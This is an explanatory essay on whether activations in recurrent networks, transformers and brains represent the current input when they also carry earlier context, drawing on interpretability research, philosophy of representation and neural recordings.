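# Do neural network activations represent inputs when they also carry earlier context?

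## How do activations come to mix the current input with earlier ones?

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, its activation, and passes it to the next. People study these vectors to learn what goes on inside a network, and they usually describe a vector by what it represents, such as the word "bank" or a dog. Some researchers treat "activation" and "representation" as synonyms. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use them interchangeably in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and mention this only in a footnote.

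Saying that activations represent inputs causes little trouble when a network processes each input independently, but many networks don't. In a language model, the activation at each word also depends on the words before it. In "she rowed to the bank", the activation at "bank" depends partly on "rowed". It is not obvious that this activation still represents "bank", and the same doubt applies to brain activity when a person listens to speech.

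Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The current input is the token that arrives at a given step or, outside language, the stimulus. The context is everything that came before it in the sequence, and the history is the context plus the current input. At the last step of "she rowed to the bank", the current input is "bank", the context is "she rowed to the", and the history is the whole sentence.

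### What "the input" refers to

Someone who claims that an activation represents the input may mean the current input, the history, or the thing in the world that the input is about, such as the edge of a river. Two sentences can share one of these and differ in another. "She rowed to the bank" and "she took the cheque to the bank" end in the same token but have different histories and refer to different places. "She rowed to the bank" and "she rowed to the shore" end in different tokens but describe more or less the same event.

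Researchers who study the senses have long had to distinguish a signal from what it is about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how the world produces a sensory input, which in turn produces an internal state. Its example is a simple cell in primary visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. The cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture. Under the loosest notion of representation the paper discusses, a state represents anything it carries information about, so the cell plausibly represents all three at once.

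Their chain contains a single sensory input, but a sequence contains many, so we also have to ask whether an activation represents the current input or earlier ones, in addition to whether it represents the signal or the world.

An image classifier is normally a feedforward network, in which activity runs one way from the picture to the label, and it keeps no state between pictures. Once it is trained, a photograph of a dog produces the same activations whether the previous photograph showed a cat or a truck. People can still disagree about whether a unit represents a patch of pixels or a dog's ear, but whatever activates the unit is in the current picture.

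Some habits of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, come from work on networks of this kind. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how Zeiler and Fergus in 2014 visualised the filters of the image classifier AlexNet and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Karpathy and colleagues in 2015 and Li and colleagues in 2016 then applied the approach to networks that process text in sequence, where they found neurons that tracked quotes, brackets and line length. Unlike an edge detector, a neuron that tracks line length depends on earlier inputs, because the current character alone doesn't show how long the line is.

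### Recurrent networks

The older way to give a network a memory is to feed its own state back into it. A recurrent network computes

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t))

where x(t) is the current input, h(t) is the activation after that input (usually called the hidden state), and f is a fixed function that the network acquires in training. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, define such a network by four items: the set of possible input symbols, the number of dimensions of the state, the function f, and a starting state h(0).

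The function f only ever takes two arguments, the last state and the new input. But the last state came out of f as well. Written out for three steps,

h(3) = f(f(f(h(0), x(1)), x(2)), x(3))

so h(3) is a function of the entire history. Cotterell and colleagues describe the hidden state as a compact summary of everything so far, constant in size however long the text gets.

A state that summarizes the inputs so far can leave out which one came last. In one of their toy networks, the state is a pair of counters. The words "great", "nice" and "good" add one to the first counter, and "awful", "bad" and "abysmal" add one to the second. The state is (1, 1) after both "good, awful" and "awful, good". You can tell from (1, 1) that the network has read one positive word and one negative word, but no procedure can work out which came last.

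Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, built recurrent networks that had to learn f from data. He added "context units" to an ordinary network. After each step, the network copied the values of its hidden units, one for one, into the context units, and at the next step the hidden units received those old values along with the new input. Elman contrasted these hidden units, which must handle an external input and a previous internal state together, with those in feedforward networks, which recode the input pattern.

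Elman's smallest experiment shows why a network would need to mix the current input with earlier ones. He prepared a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive-or of the two random bits before it (1 if they differed, 0 if they matched). His network, which had two hidden units, received one bit at a time and had to predict the next. Neither random bit alone helps predict the third, so a network without memory could do no better than guess. After 600 passes through the stream, the network's error dropped only where a correct prediction was possible.

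One hidden unit became highly active when the recent inputs were all the same, and the other when they alternated. Neither was a detector for 1 or for 0. A unit that represented the current bit would have been of little use, because the task depended on the pattern across neighbouring bits.

### Transformers and the residual stream

Most current language models use a different design, the transformer, which mixes inputs in a different way. The model first looks up a vector for each token, its embedding. Here the token "bank" gets the same vector in every sentence, apart from any information about its position. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at that position to which every layer adds its output. Barez and colleagues write the stream after any number of layers as the sum of the embedding and everything the attention modules and multilayer perceptrons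 (MLPs) have added so far. They leave out normalisation, a rescaling step, to keep the formula simple.

An MLP is a small feedforward network that works on each position separately, so it can transform what is already at a position but cannot fetch anything from elsewhere. Fetching is the job of attention. An attention module consists of several heads, and each head at position i does the following. It computes a score for every position j up to and including i. It converts the scores into positive weights a(i, j) that sum to one. Then it multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a matrix W, fixed after training, and adds up the results according to the weights:

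output at i = sum over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · r(j) · W

where r(j) is the residual stream at position j as it stood before the layer. The model adds this output to the stream at position i. The condition j ≤ i makes the attention causal: later tokens contribute nothing to earlier positions.

In a standard transformer, only attention mixes context into activations. *Sightline* (2026), a paper on data flow in software built around language models, bases its theory on this fact. It notes that hybrid models are an exception because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions by carrying a running state along the sequence.

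*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows what attention adds by considering a transformer with no layers, which predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. This model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it can't do better than such pair statistics, because the activation at "Barack" is the same whatever came earlier. An attention layer adds information from earlier positions to that activation. A second layer brings in vectors that already contain information the first layer moved from even earlier positions.

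A recurrent network recomputes a single state at every step, so information about an old input lasts only if the update function f preserves it each time. A transformer keeps a separate vector for every position and builds each one by addition. Elhage and colleagues point out that information, once added, stays in its subspace (a set of directions within the larger vector) unless another layer actively removes it, and they saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove information. They also found that token embeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves room for other information. They objected to the common practice of calling these vectors "embeddings" because part of the space in them is often reserved for information about tokens at other positions.

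Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) had questioned the same practice earlier, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They listed places where researchers had assumed without argument that a vector keeps the identity of its word. Researchers had drawn attention as lines between words, although the lines connect mixtures of several words. They had also tested vectors for properties of a word without checking how much of the word was left. Brunner and colleagues then estimated the mixing in BERT, a language model whose attention runs in both directions, by measuring how sensitive each vector was to each token of the sentence. A token's contribution to the vector at its own position fell steadily with depth, though it typically remained the largest single contribution. This gives only limited support for labeling vectors by their tokens, because the sequences averaged 58 tokens and the largest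 of 58 contributions can still be small.

### Reading the current input off a mixed state

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

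The simplest possible probe is a threshold on a single number, and a network whose whole state is one number is enough to show what mixing does to it. Let the inputs be 0 or 1, let the state start at 0, and let

h(t) = a · h(t−1) + x(t)

where the constant a sets how much of the old state carries over. Take a = 0.5. The inputs 1, 1, 0 produce the states 1, 1.5 and 0.75. The inputs 0, 0, 1 produce 0, 0 and 1. With a = 0.9 the same sequences end at 1.71 and at 1. Here are the final states for every sequence of three inputs:

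| Inputs | Current input | Final state, a = 0.5 | Final state, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.71 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.71 |

In both columns, the state depends on all three inputs, so both networks mix the current input with earlier ones. The four sequences that end in 0, for example, produce four different states. With a = 0.5, a threshold at 1 still always identifies the current input, because the state is at least 1 if that input was 1 and below 1 if it was 0. With a = 0.9, no threshold works. A current input of 0 can produce the state 1.71, which is higher than the state 1 that a current input of 1 can produce. Reversing the rule, so that states below the threshold indicate a 1, also fails because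 a current input of 0 can produce the state 0.

The result for a = 0.5 holds for sequences of any length. When the current input is 1, the state is at least 1. When the input is 0, the state is a times the previous state, which is always below 1/(1 − a), the limit the state approaches during an endless run of 1s. The state after a 0 is therefore below a/(1 − a), which is at most 1 when a is 0.5 or less. For any larger a, a long enough run of 1s followed by a 0 leaves the state above the threshold of 1. With a = 0.6, three 1s followed by a 0 give a state of 1.176.

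Whether the current input can be read from a mixed state depends on how heavily the context is weighted and what kind of readout is allowed. In the a = 0.9 network, a threshold at 1 classifies seven of the eight sequences correctly and fails on the one where the earlier inputs contribute most. A rule with several cut-offs would classify all eight correctly, as long as the states are far enough apart to distinguish. Someone who also knew the previous state could subtract its contribution and recover the current input exactly.

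Attention can produce the same reversal. Suppose the stream at each position is a single number equal to the input, and one head at the third position averages the three inputs, multiplies the average by W, and adds the result to the stream. If W is 1, the inputs 1, 1, 0 give 0.67 and the inputs 0, 0, 1 give 1.33, and a threshold at 1 correctly separates third inputs of 0 from third inputs of 1 in all eight sequences. If W is 4, the same two sequences give 2.67 and 2.33. The sequence ending in 0 now gives the larger number, and since 0, 0, 0 still gives 0, no threshold can separate them.

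A real residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Unlike the toy model, a trained transformer can therefore write context into directions that the current token does not use, where a probe for the token can ignore it. The architecture does not require this, so only measurements on trained models can show how far they do it.

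## What must be true of a state for it to represent an input?

Suppose a probe can identify the current token from a trained model's activations. Some researchers would conclude from this alone that the activations represent the token. Others would ask whether the model uses the information, and many philosophers would ask what would count as an activation misrepresenting the token. These people could agree on every number in the network and still disagree about what it represents, because they have different standards for representation.

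Baker and colleagues sort the standards into three levels. The most permissive requires only that a state carry information about something. A stricter one requires that the information be usable, meaning that it is relevant to the system's goals, is in a format the system could read, or both. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information, so that the state affects what happens downstream. They don't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research, but people do switch between them. At a conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which standard they think with and which they publish with. Some said they think about use and publish about usability, and nobody said the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it is a reason to check how much of a claim about representation is supported by the evidence.

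### Carrying information

On the permissive standard, any non-constant function of some data represents that data. A recurrent state is a function of the input history, so it represents that history, and usually its parts as well. For example, the toy network with a = 0.5 has a state of 1.25 after the inputs 1, 0, 1. If you know that it has read three inputs, you can work out from 1.25 that the current input was 1, that the one before it was 0, and that there were two 1s in all. The state therefore represents the current input, the context and their combination, and this standard gives no reason to treat any one of them as its content more than the others.

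A state can represent two inputs together without representing either one separately. Baker and colleagues require a state to depend statistically on whatever it represents. Suppose the inputs are fair coin flips and the state is the exclusive-or of the last two. The state is a non-constant function of the pair, so it represents the pair. But whatever the state's value, each input still has a one-half chance of being 1, so the state does not depend statistically on either input alone.

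The philosopher Fred Dretske put the idea of carrying information into an exact form. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defined it like this:

A signal r carries the information that s is F when the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here s is the thing the signal is about, F is a property of it, and k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if the probability of petrol, given the reading, is 1. One reason Dretske required a probability of 1 is that, with a lower threshold, information could be lost over a series of steps that each met it. Suppose the threshold were 90 percent. A copy that matched the original 91 percent of the time would meet it, and so would a second copy that matched the first 91 percent of the time, but the second copy could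 match the original less than 90 percent of the time.

The k in the definition matters for mixed states. In the network with two word counters, the state (1, 1) carries no information by itself about which word came last, but a receiver who also knows that the previous state was (1, 0) can tell that it was negative. Dretske's own example is from chess. If you learn that a knight is not on one square, you can work out where it is if you already know that every other square it could have reached is occupied. We therefore can't say whether a mixed state carries information about the current input without specifying what else the receiver knows.

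People normally expect that a representation can be wrong and that it has a definite content. Carrying information does not give a state either feature, and Dretske accepted this. He held that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck, and that a signal has no unique informational content, since anything that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

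The toy network with a = 0.9 shows why the missing possibility of error matters. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, its state is 1.71. No other sequence of three inputs produces that state, so it carries perfect information that the current input was 0. Yet one might say that the network has mistaken a 0 for a 1, because 1.71 is higher than the state that a current input of 1 sometimes produces. Baker and colleagues make the same point with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The person's visual system carries just as much information about location as anyone else's, but the person reaches to the wrong side of things, and one would naturally say that the system misrepresents where things are.

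### Who can read the state, and what for

One way to allow for error is to specify what kind of decoder reads the state. Researchers commonly count a property as represented when a linear decoder can extract it, and for a state that is a single number, a linear decoder is just a threshold. By this test, the network with a = 0.5 represents its current input and the one with a = 0.9 doesn't, although both carry the information. The state 1.71 can now count as a mistake, because a threshold at 1 misreads it as a 1. Baker and colleagues allow for this kind of misrepresentation, where even the best decoder of a limited type gets some cases wrong.

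However, the error depends on the decoder as much as on the state, and a rule with several cut-offs would remove it. Baker and colleagues draw a comparison with an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only to someone who has the key and can use it. They add that the retina could count as representing the identity of objects if the decoder is allowed to be as complicated as the rest of the visual system.

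Usefulness, the other half of usability, affects what a state represents. Their example is the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds to faces. Suppose it responds identically to an electrical outlet that looks like a face. Judged only by the information it carries, the response represents "a face or something face-like". If the task is to find other people, the response to the outlet is a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor calls the difficulty of ruling out such either-or contents the disjunction problem, according to *Covariance II*, a chapter about him.

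Mixing context into a state creates disjunctions of this kind within a sequence. With a = 0.9 and three inputs, a state of at least 1 means "the current input is 1, or it is 0 and two 1s came before it". Reading the state as "the current input is 1" and treating the other case as error requires a reason to exclude that case. A task can provide one, but it can also give a reason not to read the state as representing the current input alone. In Elman's exclusive-or stream, a probe might recover the second random bit of a triple from the hidden units, but that bit alone would not help the network predict the next one.

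Baker and colleagues concede that the usability standard offers no way to settle disagreements about what the task is. They also note that researchers often treat any variation their chosen task doesn't explain as noise, when it may reflect something real that nobody measured. Someone who averages a word's activations over many sentences treats context as noise in this way.

Actual use is harder to establish, because it requires evidence that changing the state changes what the system does. Even that evidence doesn't settle what the state represents. Researchers have known for decades that the optic tectum, a structure in the frog's brain, responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at them, but they still argue over whether its activity represents "food" or "small moving thing". With a mixed state, it can also be unclear which part of the state had the effect. If an experimenter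 alters the activation at "bank" and the output changes, the change may be due to the part that came from "rowed".

### Functions and consumers

Many philosophers determine what a state represents by asking what the state is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories on which content depends on the functions of the systems that produce or use a representation. These theories are attractive because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Feser (2010) illustrates this with Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. When the doorbell rings by itself, it still means that someone is at the button, because its function is to indicate that. In Stich's summary of Dretske's later theory, a state that indicates F represents F if indicating F is its function.

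For a network that learns, the function would come from learning. Dretske identified the content of a belief with the kind of information that the underlying structure developed to carry. He also thought that recognising something requires discarding information. When you see an apple, you get information about its colour, size and surroundings as well as the fact that it is an apple, and you recognise it as an apple only when some internal state keeps that fact and drops the rest. By this standard, neither toy network recognises its current input, because its state also keeps the context. A unit that fires whenever the state of the a = 0.5 network reaches 1 would recognise a current input of 1, because its output is the same for every history that ends in 1. So for Dretske, a state is about the current input and not the history if learning shaped it to carry information about the current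 input and it no longer carries the rest.

This doesn't favour the token reading of language models. A language model's basic training rewards good next-token predictions, so it preserves information about the current token only as far as it helps prediction. The theory itself is also disputed: in *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argued that Dretske's attempt to get representation by joining correlation to function fails, though he thought parts of the failure pointed towards a better theory.

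In Ruth Millikan's alternative, what a signal means depends on how its receivers, or consumers, respond to it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which respond to a leopard alarm by running into trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. A call is true in the circumstance where the listeners' response would help them survive, so the leopard alarm means a leopard, whatever prompted the monkey that gave it.

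Training could attach two consumers to the a = 0.5 network. One unit should light a lamp exactly when the current input is 1, and it does so when the state is at least 1. The other should ring a bell after two 1s in a row, and it does so when the state is at least 1.5. Both units are correct on sequences of any length. After 1, 1, 1 the state is 1.75, so the lamp lights and the bell rings. On Millikan's view, this state means that the current input is 1 for the lamp's unit and that the last two inputs were 1s for the bell's unit. A mixed state is therefore about the current input when its consumer does something that is appropriate only to the current input, however much context the state carries.

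Errors now occur where one would expect them. If the lamp is attached to the a = 0.9 network with the same threshold, it lights after 1, 1, 0 when it shouldn't, so the state has misrepresented the input. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device can have a proper function (roughly, what it is there to do) and still be unable to perform it, because whatever produced it was working under abnormal conditions. A run of 1s would be an abnormal condition for this lamp.

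Defining a state's content by its consumer can also mean that the state represents something other than the input. DeLancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* discusses bacteria whose internal magnets, called magnetosomes, steer them away from oxygen-rich water. The magnets would indicate north on an account based on what they respond to, but on a consumer-based account they indicate the direction away from oxygen, which is what matters to the bacterium. A probe is also a consumer, but it is the researcher's tool and not part of the network. Even if a probe can identify a token from an activation, that doesn't show that anything in the network uses the activation to do so.

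The difficulty in a real network is that a state has many consumers. In a transformer, every later layer reads the residual stream, and so do the attention heads at later positions. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, doubts that the idea of a dedicated consumer extends to systems with many stages of processing, and he instead bases content on correlations that the whole system exploits. On his account, a state must raise or lower the probability of some condition throughout a region of cases, for a single underlying reason. The state's content is fixed by whichever of these correlations figures directly in a causal explanation of how the system performs its task.

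The correlation between the frog's nerve cells and little black things helps to explain how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things tend to be food. The correlation with food helps to explain it directly, without that addition, so Shea takes food as the content. As a rough check, he suggests imagining each correlation a bit stronger or weaker and seeing which change would most affect the system's success.

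In the case of the lamp, the correlation between the state and the current input directly explains success. The state also correlates with the number of 1s among the last three inputs, but this helps explain the lamp's success only because that number correlates with the current input. If the job of the two word counters is to say whether a review is mostly favourable, making them better indicators of the running totals would help a great deal, but making them better indicators of the latest word would help little. Their state therefore represents the totals, even though the latest word always changes it.

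Shea's check is sometimes inconclusive. He applies it to ALCOVE, a network that sorts objects into categories and has a middle layer whose units each respond to one object. If the middle layer confuses two objects from the same category, the network still picks the right category, so the check doesn't settle whether the layer represents objects or categories. Shea favors objects because a route from features to objects to categories better explains how the network gets its answer. By the same reasoning, whether a middle layer of a language model represents a token or something broader might depend on the layers around it.

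Some indeterminacy remains even then. Shea describes a toy robot that looks for a power source and accepts that nothing settles whether its internal state represents the location of a power source or of something worth reaching. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats indeterminacy as a leading reason people suspect that the project of deriving content from natural facts may fail. A researcher who can't say whether an activation represents a token or its meaning may therefore have found a general limit of these theories rather than a problem specific to mixed states.

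### Does calling it a representation explain anything?

A state might have causes, effects and a history of training without representing anything. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, reports William Ramsey's demand that a representation satisfy a "job description" by playing a role in the system that makes it a representation and not just another cause. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, use a row of dominoes to show how easily a state can fail to meet that demand. The second domino falls because the first did, and makes the third fall. Saying that the second represents the first to the third adds nothing, since any effect of the first is already present in the second's fall.

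A recurrent network's next state depends only on its present state and the next input, so saying that the present state also represents an earlier input adds nothing to the calculation. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya set two further conditions for representation. The state must be able to occur when what it stands for is absent, and the system must be able, at least in principle, to discover its own mistake. If you mistake a rope for a snake, you expect it to be able to move and bite, and you can find out that you were wrong. But a feedforward classifier that labels a young face with painted wrinkles as old has made no mistake by the criterion it uses, since the wrinkles it responded to were there.

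By that standard, the current token is a poor candidate for what a language model represents, because the model receives it exactly and doesn't have to infer it. The sense of "bank" is a better candidate, because the model has to infer it from context and can get it wrong. If a model processed "bank" in "she rowed to the bank" as a riverbank, and the next words were "and asked the teller for a loan", it could detect the mismatch.

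Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya also object to basing functions on past selection or training, because the past lies outside the system and can't play a causal role in it now. Shea answers that the internal states explain how the system produces its outputs, while the history explains why it is a system that produces them. That seems right for trained networks, whose weights nobody could explain without mentioning training. But Shea's answer doesn't address the complaint about dominoes, which is that we can explain the next step without mentioning what the state is about.

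Richmond thinks it is a mistake to start by looking for a definition of representation. In his view, talking about representation lets scientists use the structure of one domain to understand another. If you found a computer on a beach, you could predict what it would do by describing its voltages as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logic gates. Descriptions of mixed states can also be judged by how well they help us predict what the network will do. Saying that a state represents the number of positive and negative words so far lets you predict how any further word will affect the counters, while saying that it represents the latest word doesn't. Richmond's approach therefore gives a reason to prefer the first description without a theory of what representation is, but it isn't enough to tell us what the network itself can get wrong.

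### A sceptical argument

All of these accounts allow some mixed states to represent the current input. A more radical argument denies it for every one of them. The neuroscientists Walter Freeman and Romain Brette have both drawn sceptical conclusions from the way brain responses change with context, and a general version of the argument runs:

1. A pattern of activity represents an input only if it goes with that input in the same way in every context.
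2. In networks that mix context into their activations, no pattern goes with an input in that way.
3. So in these networks no pattern represents an input.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

One of the two demands in Premise 1 is that the same input must always produce the same pattern. That is too strict even for ordinary symbols, since the same word has a different shape in each person's handwriting. In the a = 0.5 network, a current input of 1 produces four different states over three steps, and the lamp responds correctly to all of them. A pattern can also represent an input the first time it occurs. Shea borrows Millikan's example of a honeybee dance at an angle that no bee has danced before. The dance still directs other bees to nectar because the rule that links angles to directions covers it. Most long texts are new to a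 language model, and so are most of the activations they produce, but a rule could cover those activations too.

The other demand is that the same pattern must always come from the same input. The word "here" is a counterexample, because it refers to a different place each time the speaker moves, and every listener knows that it means wherever the speaker is. Dretske gives the similar case of "I am sick", which means the same whoever says it but is about a different person each time. Codes that need a key work in the same way. If a sender combines each message bit with a key bit by exclusive-or, a transmitted 1 stands for 1 when the key is 0, and for 0 when the key is 1. The transmitted bit alone gives no information about the message, but anyone who also has the key can work out the message exactly, and for them the bit clearly represents it.

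A defender of premise 1 can reply that this is too generous, because with a rich enough key any state would represent anything. If the key contained the current input, even a state that never varied would "reveal" it. The final clause of Dretske's definition rules this out by requiring that the probability given k alone be less than 1, so the state has to add something that the key doesn't supply.

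A reader can interpret "here" or the secret code only with the missing information. Network designs differ in whether they keep such information available. In a transformer, a later layer can use the vectors at earlier positions when it processes the current activation. A recurrent network that overwrites its only state loses the previous one unless it has stored a copy, as Elman's context units did.

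Part of premise 1 still holds, because a pattern needs one general connection to the input it represents. Shea imagines a shade of green that marks dangerous bacteria in meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who learned to avoid green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right by luck, because no single reason connects the two cases. Similarly, a unit that correlated with a token in legal documents and with the same token in poetry, but for unrelated reasons, would not have one general connection to that token. The connection between pattern and input may therefore change with context, as long as one rule governs the changes and something in the network can apply it.

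Premise 2 is true of whole activation vectors in many networks, but it can be false of their parts. For example, a state could consist of two numbers, the current input and the sum of all earlier inputs. After the inputs 0, 1, 1 the state is (1, 1), and after 1, 1, 1 it is (1, 2). The state as a whole depends on context, but its first number doesn't. The part that is independent of context doesn't have to be a single unit. If the network instead stored the sum and the difference of those two numbers, both would vary with context, but half their total would always equal the current input.

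Even a state with no room for separate parts can have a stable property. In the a = 0.5 network, the whole state is one number that changes with every history, but a value of at least 1 still goes with a current input of 1 in all of them. So premise 2 is an empirical claim that someone has to check for each network. Brunner and colleagues' measurements on BERT don't settle it, because even a token that contributes more than any other to its own vector may contribute differently in different contexts. A sceptic could also grant that a stable part exists but deny that the network uses it.

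The sceptic's argument is strongest against a network that keeps only the exclusive-or of its last two inputs. If those inputs are fair coin flips, nothing in the state is stably connected with the current input, and no later stage can recover it because the network has discarded the previous input. The sceptic is right that such a state does not represent the current input. However, the state still correlates, in every context, with whether the last two inputs differed.

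## What do recordings from brains show about responses that depend on earlier activity?

When an animal is shown the same picture twice, its brain usually responds differently each time. Some of this variation occurs because the response depends on what the brain was already doing when the picture appeared, though experimenters have traditionally averaged over many repeats and treated all the variation as noise. The sceptical argument against representation depends on the claim that no pattern of activity goes with an input in the same way in every context. Recordings from brains give some idea of how far that claim holds.

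### Ongoing activity and hidden changes

Buonomano and Maass (2009), in *State-dependent computations*, proposed that the cortex processes a stimulus through its interaction with the network's internal state. Coding is state-dependent when the response to a stimulus varies with the activity already under way in the network. In their account, the internal state includes ongoing spiking (the electrical pulses that neurons are sending each other at the time) and "hidden" conditions such as short-term synaptic plasticity.

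Goel and Buonomano (2014) explain in *Timing as an intrinsic property of neural networks* that when a neuron fires twice in quick succession, the second pulse can have a larger or smaller effect on the receiving neuron than the first, because the first temporarily changed the synapse between them. Electrodes that pick up spikes normally can't detect this change directly, so it stays hidden until another stimulus arrives and the network responds differently.

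Suppose a synapse transmits at full strength after a rest, but at half strength if it was active in the last 200 milliseconds. A flash produces a response of 1, and the receiving neuron then goes silent. An identical flash 100 milliseconds later produces 0.5. Between the flashes, a recording of the neuron's spikes would show no trace of the first flash. A flash half as bright after a rest would also produce 0.5, so a downstream cell that receives only this response can't distinguish a dim flash from a repeated bright one.

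In work on recurrent networks, the "hidden state" is the activation h(t), and a researcher can read every number in it. "Hidden" means something different for brains, where even a perfect record of which neurons are firing leaves out part of what determines the next response.

Goel and Buonomano compare the brain to a pond, where the ripples from a second pebble depend on the ripples already there. In a simulation they describe, 500 connected neurons received two identical pulses 100 milliseconds apart. Some neurons fired in response to only one pulse, because the synapses had not had time to return to their initial condition before the second pulse.

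Responses that depend on earlier activity can be useful to animals. Goel and Buonomano report recordings from female crickets, which find males by their song. Certain neurons fired when four sound pulses came 15 milliseconds apart, but not when the gap was 5 or 60 milliseconds. The females also moved towards the song most when the gap was about 15 milliseconds. Such a neuron responds to the current pulse only if earlier pulses came at the right times, and it would be less useful to the cricket if it responded to every pulse. On accounts of representation that consider what a response is for, the neuron represents the rhythm of the song rather than the latest pulse.

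### Reading an earlier letter from the visual cortex

Classical theories treat vision as a series of separate frames, so the visual cortex seems a better place to find responses that represent the current input. Nikolić, Häusler and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Fading Memory for Stimulus Properties in the Primary Visual Cortex*, tested this in lightly anaesthetised cats. They showed the cats letters for 100 milliseconds each, usually with a 100-millisecond blank between letters. They recorded from up to 124 units at once, each a single neuron or a few neurons pooled together. One cat saw the sequences ABC, DBC and ADC. Two others saw ABE, CBE, ADE and CDE.

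Nikolić and colleagues then trained simulated neurons, called readouts, to distinguish between two letters using the recordings. Each readout took a weighted sum of the recorded activity at one moment and fired if the sum passed a threshold. A readout is therefore a linear probe that resembles a cell receiving signals from the visual cortex. The researchers scored the readouts on trials they had not used in training, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

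Across 16 recordings from four cats, accuracy for the first letter peaked during the second letter, at about 80 percent on average. Accuracy for the second letter peaked during the third, at about 75 percent. The memory went back only one letter, because the third letter mostly erased information about the first. Time alone doesn't explain the loss, since in one cat a letter shown by itself was still easy to identify after 450 milliseconds, but at the same delay in a three-letter sequence accuracy had fallen to chance.

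In a control experiment, Nikolić and colleagues replaced the second letter with a blank white screen. The response to the screen still revealed which letter had come before it. In some recordings, firing dropped to its resting level after a letter and carried little or no information about the letter, but the information returned when firing rose again. Something other than the recorded spikes must have preserved it. The synaptic changes that Buonomano and Maass call hidden could do this, although Nikolić and colleagues also consider inhibition and feedback from higher areas.

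The cats that saw four sequences provide the best evidence about the current input, because both the first and second letters varied. In one cat, separate readouts for the two letters were each right about 70 percent of the time using the same stretch of activity. The readout for the second letter was not given the first letter, so a downstream cell receiving the same activity could identify the current letter much better than chance without knowing the context. The cell would still make many errors, but context would not necessarily explain all of them, because accuracy also depended on how many spikes were available. A real cell may receive signals from many more neurons than the electrodes recorded.

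Nikolić and colleagues trained linear readouts that fired for AB and CD but not for AD and CB, so the cortex must have combined the letters in some way other than adding the new letter's effect to what was left of the old one. If it had only added them, each response would be a part due to the first letter plus a part due to the second. The responses to AB and CD would then have the same total as the responses to AD and CB, because both totals contain the same four parts. A weighted sum keeps totals equal, so no linear readout could put AB and CD above its threshold while keeping AD and CB below it. This is the exclusive-or problem that Elman set his small network, except that here the cortex had already combined the letters and a threshold was enough to read off the answer.

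However, the best weights for a readout changed quickly and could switch sign every 50 to 100 milliseconds. When Nikolić and colleagues tested a readout at times it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy fell to chance. One trained on activity from 350 to 450 milliseconds after the start sometimes did worse than chance between 150 and 250 milliseconds. The experimenters could choose the right weights because they knew when each letter had appeared, but a cell with fixed synapses can't switch weights like this. Nikolić and colleagues therefore also trained readouts to use one set of weights over intervals as long as 300 milliseconds. These were less accurate but still well above chance.

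Neurons in the primary visual cortex usually fire most just after the image changes, and this early firing is also the most informative about the new image. But it also depends on the previous image, so Eriksson, Valentiniene and Papaioannou (2010), in *Relating Information, Encoding and Adaptation*, warn against concluding that it encodes the new image alone. They hypothesize that the neurons encode a combination of the two images, and that the balance between them shifts over time.

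In the terms of Baker and colleagues, the cat experiments show that information about both letters is usable, at least by a simple reader, but not that the brain uses it. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it is unclear how anyone could get direct evidence. They also leave open whether such long-lasting responses occur in awake animals.

### How much it helps to know the state

Panzeri, Safaai and colleagues (2016), in *Implications of the Dependence of Neuronal Activity on Neural Network States*, use a simple model to show what a reader loses when it doesn't have the state. They write the response r to a stimulus s as

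r = g(θ) · f(s) + b(θ)

where f(s) is the neuron's typical response to the stimulus, θ is the state of the network, g is a gain that scales the response up or down, and b is background firing that the stimulus doesn't affect.

Suppose f is 4 for a weak stimulus and 8 for a strong one. In an excitable state, where g is 1.25 and b is 1, the weak stimulus produces 1.25 × 4 + 1 = 6. In a sluggish state, where g is 0.75 and b is 0, the strong stimulus also produces 0.75 × 8 = 6. A reader that receives only the 6 can't determine which stimulus occurred. If it also receives the state, it can subtract b and divide by g, which gives 4 in the excitable state and 8 in the sluggish one.

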